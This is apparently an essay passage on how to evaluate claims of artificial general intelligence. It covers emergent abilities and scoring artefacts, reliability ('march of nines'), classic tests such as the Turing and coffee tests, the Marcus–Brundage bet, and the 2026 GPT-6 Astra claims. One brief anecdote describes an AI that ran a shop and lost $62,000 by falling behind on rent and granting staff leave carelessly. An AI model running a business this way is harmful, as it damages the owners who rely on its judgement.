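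Impressive results don't have to come late. The Atari learner and the language models of the early 2020s produced them long before their makers claimed the work was finished. But a design like OpenCog, in which separate teams build separate parts, may well depend more on its last few parts than a network that learns all its abilities together does.

### Do sudden gains come from the model or the scoring rule?

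Goertzel predicted that most AGI programs would perform very poorly on unfamiliar tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in one large jump. Some results with language models looked like small versions of this. Wei and colleagues called abilities such as multi-step reasoning "emergent" because larger models had them and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

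In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact-match scores, which give no credit for an almost correct answer, rose sharply, while the probability the models assigned to the correct text improved smoothly.

For example, suppose an answer has ten digits, a model is equally likely to get each digit right, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

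| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column seems to jump. As in the ten-part system, performance depends on multiplying ten things together, so an observer can't tell from a graph of exact scores whether a system has just acquired its last vital part or has become slightly better at every digit. Scoring each digit separately would help, because if that score also jumps, the scoring rule is not the explanation.

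Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to jump in ability by choosing how to measure their performance, and found that most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes their conclusion that the abilities "evaporate". It points out that they counted a result as emergent only if it passed a very strict threshold, which would tend to keep the count low. The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but not that scoring rules created all the others.

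Later studies found jumps that a change of scoring rule does not remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites several in which sharp transitions appeared in continuous measures, in results on single examples, and in a network's internal representations during a single training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal by Du and colleagues to compare models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. They call an ability emergent if models that predict text less well lack it and models that predict text better have it. Comparing models this way makes a jump easier to anticipate, because developers can watch a model's predictions improve during training.

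Another possibility is that many abilities appear together because they all depend on one other ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. The paper also mentions training that makes models better at following instructions. Before such training, a model might have known enough to solve a problem but misunderstood what the tester wanted. This would be a modest form of synergy, since one improvement makes several existing abilities usable.

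Scoring rules explain some sudden gains but not all, and researchers still can't generally tell which ones reflect a real change inside the model. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in 2026, but this rise is also hard to interpret because the test squares its efficiency scores and the harness changed along with the models.

Exact scores are what matter to a customer, since a bank, for example, has no use for a transfer with nine of its ten digits right. The smoother measure is better for judging whether a method is making progress, because it may show improvement years before the exact score does.

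### How far a demonstration is from dependable use

A demonstration that comes late in a research project may still come early in the development of a product. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that demos leave him "extremely unimpressed". He used driving as his example in what Roytburg (2025) called a sobering assessment of progress toward AGI. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and it drove perfectly. He thought the finished product was very close, but more than a decade later he still considered self-driving far from done.

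Karpathy calls the remaining work a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He reckons each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years. If a car makes two trips a day, one nine means a failure every five days on average, three nines mean one every 500 days, and four mean one about every 14 years.

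This is why a perfect ride was such weak evidence of reliability. A car that completes 99.99% of its trips is only about 1.1 times as likely to manage one perfect trip as a car that completes 90%. It is more than 190 times as likely to manage fifty in a row. Karpathy thinks a demo that people can try for themselves is somewhat better than one prepared for them, but he would still want to see the product.

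Karpathy limits the argument to work in which failure does serious harm. He includes professional software, where one mistake might expose the personal details of millions of people. A person can throw away a bad draft or a broken hobby program, so a system that works 90 percent of the time can be useful for those jobs straight away. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to solve basic perception and common sense first, and that current models already come with much of this. Karpathy only partly agreed, since he still saw many gaps in what language models understand.

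The distinction he draws still matters for claims about AGI, although models have improved a great deal since that interview and his "constant work" is a rule of thumb from one industry. One perfect drive was good evidence that an early version of self-driving existed, and the 1986 truck was a fair proof of concept for automatic steering, but neither showed when people would no longer need a driving licence.

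### The AGI Sputnik moment

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which convinced the public that space technology was possible and started a race that both superpowers funded for many years. Goertzel hoped a demonstration would do the same for AGI. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* dates the phrase to a 2011 interview, but he was already using it in October 2010.

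At the time, he needed money to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated child that could respond sensibly to a request to build something surprising out of blocks. He estimated that 33 people could develop it from the OpenCog design in about five years, for $25 million in the United States or as little as $10 million elsewhere. Wealthy people he spoke to were interested but not confident enough to fund it, and a professor at their local university would probably have told them that human-level AI was centuries away. A great demonstration would have changed their minds, but he couldn't produce one without their money.

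His own theory made this problem worse. He estimated that his team had built perhaps 40% of the design, and complained that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of a brain's functions. In the invented model, a system with four of its ten parts scores 0.07. If the parts of OpenCog interacted that strongly, donors would have had to pay for most of the system before seeing anything that could persuade them.

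Goertzel expected a successful demonstration to bring funding to OpenCog and many other AGI projects at once. According to LessWrong, he thought this funding would move computer science approaches ahead of rivals such as brain simulation. He and Joel Pitt also expected development to speed up so much that later attempts to regulate it would be futile or dangerous, and they wanted more AGI safety research done beforehand.

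A Sputnik moment depends on how people react, which may have little to do with how strong the evidence is. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, described on LessWrong as a Sputnik moment for narrow AI, impressed the public but was evidence only about chess. Sputnik was a better demonstration because radio amateurs in many countries could hear its signal for themselves, and a less capable machine could not have stayed in orbit.

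The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came closest to what Goertzel had described. It persuaded many investors and ordinary users that general AI might be feasible, although the system was unreliable and, according to Goertzel, not on the main path to AGI. Most of the investment that followed went into larger language models, and little went into designs like his.

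## The claims of 2026 against tests proposed in advance

ChatGPT persuaded many people that general AI was feasible, though it had passed no test that researchers had agreed on. People have proposed tests of machine intelligence since 1950, and several of them are older than every model that anyone now calls AGI.

### Four tests older than the models

In Alan Turing's imitation game, or Turing test, the conversation can cover any subject, so a good judge can sample a great deal of knowledge and reasoning. But a short conversation can't show whether the machine could finish a month's work or would remember the judge next week.

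An easy way to game the Turing test is to give the machine an excuse for its mistakes. A program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges had a reason to forgive odd answers and poor English. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, attribute such passes to superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. A user in a forum discussion of Astra dates the first meaningful passes to about GPT-4.5. That is plausible, since Turing's criterion required only five minutes with an average interrogator. Passing at that level is good evidence that a model can converse fluently, but weak evidence of most other abilities.

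The coffee test began with Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted in an interview that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a procedure. A robot starts at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has no connection with its developers. It has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

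The task combines vision, speech, movement, planning and social skills, since the robot may have knocked on the wrong door. The robot also has to improvise. For example, a drip pot still works if its top is missing, but a percolator doesn't. In most robotics research, people define the problem beforehand, but here the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could do the task in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

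They also think the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Developers could store a description of every coffee maker on the market, but not the movements for every combination of machine, cupboard and worktop. They argue that the only affordable method would be to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. This may be too optimistic, because a rich company could train a robot in ten thousand kitchens and make it skilled only in kitchens. Cheating in the demonstration itself would be even easier, by hiding a remote operator or showing the best of fifty attempts. Astra's published results concern work done on a computer, so they provide almost no evidence of how it would do on this test. A robot that used Astra as its planner would be a new system and would need its own trial.

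Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. Adams and colleagues describe a high school version, in which the system appears as a simple animated figure on a big screen in a classroom. Examiners would grade its schoolwork and how it solves problems, ask the other students about its social behaviour, and check whether its presence affected how much those students learned. Hidden staff could handle speech and gesture recognition if the system could not. That is sensible for early research, but a company that claimed a pass would have to show that its staff did nothing more.

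This test samples months of learning in several subjects. A language model with the whole syllabus already in its training data could pass every exam without learning anything in class. Astra, using tools, scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. That score measures what it knows or can look up on one day. A better trial would use a course written after the model's training ended and compare the model's work in the first week with its work in the last.

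Nilsson's employment test is the broadest of the four because it covers most of the tasks people do for pay. Adams and colleagues regard making coffee as a special case of it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the Astra results closest to this test. Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These scores show rapid progress, but an employee who failed at more than half of the workflows in AutomationBench would need close supervision.

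Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave without thinking, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops with human managers also lose money, so this is more an anecdote about poor judgement than a measurement.

Employment figures are a poor substitute for Nilsson's test because he asked whether machines could do the work, and firms may take years to adopt a machine that can. A company might also inflate its results by counting tasks when only whole jobs matter to an employer, or by leaving out the hours a colleague spends correcting the machine. A fair version of the test would give the system sixty randomly chosen jobs and the training a new employee gets, and would record every hour of human help.

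### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who criticised "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

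| Task | Level of ability |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, summarise it and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult |
| Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
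| Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Expert |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | The most proficient people |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | The most proficient people |
| Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | The most proficient people |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people |

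The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result doesn't depend on advances in hardware. A collection of ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Some tailoring of a system to each task is acceptable, since people don't write great screenplays without ever having seen a film, but it should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. If nobody has tried a task because there is no money in it, the judges may still decide that a machine could have done it.

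Brundage gave odds of 10 to 1, so he has $20,000 at stake and Marcus has $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to accept Brundage's side. (Both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result only determines who chooses the charities.)

A system that could do everything in the first two groups would score six and still need two of the last four to reach eight, a score hardly any person could reach. Success would therefore be excellent evidence of generality, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because a machine could match an educated adult at every kind of mental work and still write mediocre screenplays. Repeated failure to follow the plots of films and novels would be much stronger evidence against it, since most people can do that.

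No judges have yet ruled on Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video-game task, although those games involve no quick reactions and no story. On legal work, a researcher at Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, praised Astra for finding unsupported assumptions and approaching documents as a careful lawyer would. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* takes this praise from OpenAI's announcement, so it is best treated as a customer reference.

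Marcus's own estimates have varied. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In his first comments on Astra, collected in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Within days he said that Astra met one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The difference may just reflect what he had seen by then, but until somebody runs the trials, the count depends heavily on the observer.

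### Why it helps to name the test first

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said he thought this kind of AGI had already arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he then noted Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, adds that Huang had in mind an app that is briefly popular and then fades. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

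If people can decide what counts as success after seeing what a machine can do, some definition will nearly always fit. The following calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a narrow system has a 30% chance at each of ten tasks and a general system has a 90% chance, and that success at one task tells us nothing about the others. The probability of passing at least eight is

$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}$$

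where X is the number of passes and p is the chance at each task. This is about 93% for the general system and 0.16% for the narrow one, so reaching a threshold of eight has a likelihood ratio of about 585.

Now suppose the developers set no threshold, find that their system has passed three tasks, and announce that it passed "three demanding tests of general intelligence". A narrow system will pass at least three about 62% of the time, so the announcement alone gives readers a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favor of the claim. If they learn that the system tried ten tasks and failed seven, they should turn against the claim, because exactly three passes are about 30,000 times more probable for a narrow system. The true ratios would be less extreme because real tasks overlap. For example, a model that understands novels will probably understand films.

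Publishing every result would also solve this problem, whenever the test was proposed. But proposing the test early has the further advantage of preventing people from choosing tasks to suit a machine that already exists.

The drawback of proposing a test in advance is that developers have time to prepare. The best tests therefore fix the type of task and the passing mark years ahead but leave the contents open until the day of the test. Wozniak's test doesn't specify in advance which house the robot will visit, and the Marcus and Brundage bet requires a film that is new to the system. Adams and colleagues similarly favoured a few dozen related tasks in, say, an arbitrary preschool rather than one developers know about beforehand.

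### When it is fair to change a test

Sceptics are sometimes right to ask for more after a machine passes a test, even though people accuse them of moving the goalposts. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess like a grandmaster. Deep Blue won its match but plainly could do nothing else, so dropping chess as a test of generality corrected a mistake.

A critic who changes a test should likewise be able to name something that ordinary people can do and the successful system can't. Otherwise, the new requirement looks like a way to avoid conceding. The critic should also admit that the machine passed the old test and say what passing it showed. It helps a great deal to change the test before anyone knows who will benefit.

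Marcus and Brundage narrowed their mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the challenge and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. The original wording covered arbitrary proofs, some of which depend on many other papers that nobody has put into computer-checkable form. The revised task covers only proofs that rely on existing libraries, with perhaps a few extra pages of reading. Marcus and Brundage published the change and said what had prompted it. They also set the passing mark at 20 correct proofs out of 20, so a system that gets 95% of such proofs right would pass only about 36% of the time.

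Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of unfairly changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in September he turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is right about how difficult the tasks are. But Marcus had published them in 2024, before the definition appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. His mistake was to treat tasks that would provide strong evidence of AGI as a minimum requirement for it.

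The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that people with commercial interests have weakened the term until strong benchmark scores are enough to qualify. By their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and this meaning stayed broadly stable for years. They overstate the stability, since researchers disagreed about definitions from the start, but they are right that the founders cared about learning and coping with novelty. A definition that leaves these out makes AGI much easier to announce.

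### The case that AGI was already here in February

Seven months before the Astra launch, philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their commentary and prints replies from other philosophers.

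Chen and colleagues begin with an informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can still recognise clear cases. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

They then appeal to how people judge one another. People judge whether a colleague understands something by talking with them and seeing how they solve problems, not by looking inside their head. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates. Language models could already converse at the level of the Turing test and match human experts at some tasks. On this argument, people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so denying it to the models would be biased.

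The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied that knowing how something came about is part of the evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing imitations. In the same way, someone can, without prejudice, draw one conclusion from a person's fluent conversation and another from that of a machine built to converse fluently.

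This seems to be the best reply because it identifies the weak step in the argument. People can judge one another on little evidence because human abilities tend to occur together. Machine abilities often don't, so the same conclusion about a machine requires more evidence. Maudlin's stronger point, that a huge table of stored answers could also produce the right output, is Block's old argument, and it does much less to undermine a case based on accumulated evidence.

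Daniel Story noticed a tension in the definition. Chen and colleagues measure machines by what humans can do, but they dismiss critics' claim that general intelligence needs a body as a human-centred bias. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could only communicate by radio. Story answers that such an alien might be intelligent without meeting the commentary's definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues could resolve the tension by excluding physical skills from cognitive tasks, as DeepMind's levels do.

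Critics also objected that the models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues replied by comparing a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when somebody asked. Will Conner thought this dismissed the objection far too quickly. He considered it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. Who is right depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, which would rule out an oracle, but a definition based on cognitive tasks could include one.

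The commentary is weakest on learning. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks is itself a cognitive task that nearly all adults can do, and Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories only months earlier. David Duffy defended the models by comparing them to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming memories, and argued that such a deficit doesn't remove general intelligence. He may be right about the word "intelligence", but the commentary's definition concerns what a system can do, and people with this condition can't do most jobs without help.

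Other replies reject behavioural evidence more broadly. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who regards the commentary as a stale appeal to the Turing test, which by its nature can't distinguish intelligence from clever simulation. In a short response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise argue that behaviour alone gives no insight into the process behind it. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including new photographs, without any wider ability to reason.

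Their best evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In one study, models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same final classification. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident. Researchers found this difference by testing a second condition, much as changing the size of Roitblat's checkerboard would reveal a solver's method.

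Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic studies. In one, Daron Acemoglu estimated that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with machines that can do almost everything people do with their minds. But Acemoglu's figure was a forecast, and other studies they cite examined models from 2023. The studies are a fair objection to claims about that generation of models and a much weaker one to claims about Astra.

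### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's launch video showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The video suggests versatility, but OpenAI chose the tasks and viewers could not see how often Astra failed at them.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. At the press briefing on 3 September, he said that in a couple of years people might decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to an account in The New Stack, quoted by Siegler, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and ended with "Welcome to the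 AGI era." Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. In a separate interview, Brockman said that for him personally, "I do think we're there."

On 6 September Huang posted that AGI had arrived with Astra. He also praised the 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reports. The number of chips reflects what Astra cost to make and is not evidence of its generality. TechSpot (2026) notes that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

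Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, because his company sells AI chips. He would probably make the same claim whether or not it was true, so his statement is nearly worthless as evidence, though he could still be right.

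The same reasoning applies to Marcus, who has argued for years that language models won't lead to AGI and has a bet to win. His first reaction to Astra is more informative than his later verdict because parts of it went against his usual skepticism. He called the model impressive and said reports of a genuine advance were credible. He also felt vindicated, since Astra appeared to build the kind of symbolic models of the world that he had long recommended. He thought the main open question was how robust this ability is on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

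Brockman shared Huang's post and, Business Today reports, added that the AGI era was beginning and that people could date it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. That makes the claim impossible to test, because even if Astra failed every trial, the era could be dated from the model before or after it. Together with his remark about a spiritual concept, the statement is best read as expressing confidence in OpenAI's method. Huang made a more definite claim, about a finished system, but gave less support for it.

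Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI is not here, because nobody would dispute the real thing. This is a poor argument, since people who define AGI by learning and people who define it by paid work could keep disagreeing about almost any machine, including one that everybody found useful.

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, published a review of the public evidence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The reviewers therefore supplied their own list, which includes the four older tests, the Marcus and Brundage tasks, DeepMind's levels, robot trials and research on self-driving cars.

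Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the Society sorted the evidence into direct results for Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and cases with no comparable evidence. This is more useful than a list of passes and failures, because a system with no published result on a test may or may not be able to pass it.

The direct results come from ARC Prize, which ran ARC-AGI-3 itself, and OpenAI, which reported most of the others, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the office scores above. The results cover several abilities that people have proposed as signs of general intelligence, but they are very uneven, with a near-perfect mathematics score and failure on more than half of the automated workflows.

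The Society's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. A stronger successor could probably do at least as well, but it might not, because developers change how models respond from one version to the next, and a model that readily discloses that it is an AI would lose at once, regardless of its ability.

The Lovelace Test was also designed for earlier models. To pass, a system must create something that its designers can't explain by describing how they built it. This requirement was meant to exclude programs that only carry out their programmers' ideas. The test works badly for large neural networks because their designers can't explain in detail how the networks produce most of their outputs, including the bad ones. A pass would now be better evidence that a network is hard to understand than that it is creative.

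Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Other mathematicians still had to check it. If the proof is right, it may be the most impressive result any AI has produced, and readers could easily have credited it to Astra.

OpenAI said, however, that a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra only translated it into a form that a computer could check. The Society reasons that when abilities are spread across several systems, no single system necessarily has them all. The argument is even stronger here because OpenAI described the other model as more capable, so Astra might not have been able to find the proof.

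If the two models came from similar methods, the proof is still evidence that those methods can go further than Astra. Astra's own contribution is relevant to the last task in the Marcus and Brundage bet, although a single proof that OpenAI selected is well short of 20 out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. Their bet is about what AI systems in general can do, so its judges could perhaps consider the internal model's discovery, which doesn't count toward Huang's claim about Astra.

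According to Diario TI, the Society concluded that the published evidence is not yet enough to say that Astra has achieved AGI. That is a reasonable conclusion about the claim that Astra is a finished AGI system. It is less informative about the claim that Astra is an early version of one, for which Astra's direct results are quite strong evidence.

Forrester, a consulting firm, used much the same evidence to classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI. Its analysts, Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, named learning, collaboration and building tools as their criteria, which makes their claim easier to check than Huang's. They concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable, so it meets two of the three criteria only in part. They also expect people to supervise Astra closely, which makes "competent" a generous description.

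### Who could judge?

Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, because the companies' commercial rights depended in part on the result. According to Huxiu, the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed period, which fits Brockman's statement that the word no longer has a contractual role. OpenAI can now speak of an AGI era without having to convince a panel or risk a dispute with Microsoft.

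Such a panel would have had to answer yes or no under terms that both sides had signed, which is a great advantage. But a contract exists to divide rights and money, so a definition that suits it may be of little use to anyone but the parties.

ARC Prize is better placed to measure what AI systems can do than to judge whether they are AGI. It runs its own tests and keeps its games private, but it has declined to call Astra AGI. Information Age quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh as saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. If he is right, somebody has to weigh many results, as the AGI Society did. But the Society reviewed what others had published, so it had no results for tests that nobody had run.

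Early access is another problem. Marcus complained that enthusiasts saw Astra before its release and sceptics didn't. A company that chooses its first reviewers can influence opinion for weeks, even if every reviewer is honest.

The Marcus and Brundage bet avoids several of these faults. A sceptic and an optimist chose the tasks together, and they have to agree on the judges. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months over a decision, and give an opinion on how general the successful systems are. A company with a serious claim could copy this by agreeing on the tasks and judges with its harshest informed critic before the trial, and then handing over the system.

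Such judges would still have to decide what deserves a Pulitzer Prize, and they might mark a book down if they knew a machine had written it, or mark it up out of astonishment. For the written tasks, the organisers can guard against this by mixing the machine's obituaries with new ones by newspaper writers, removing the names and having the judges rank them all.
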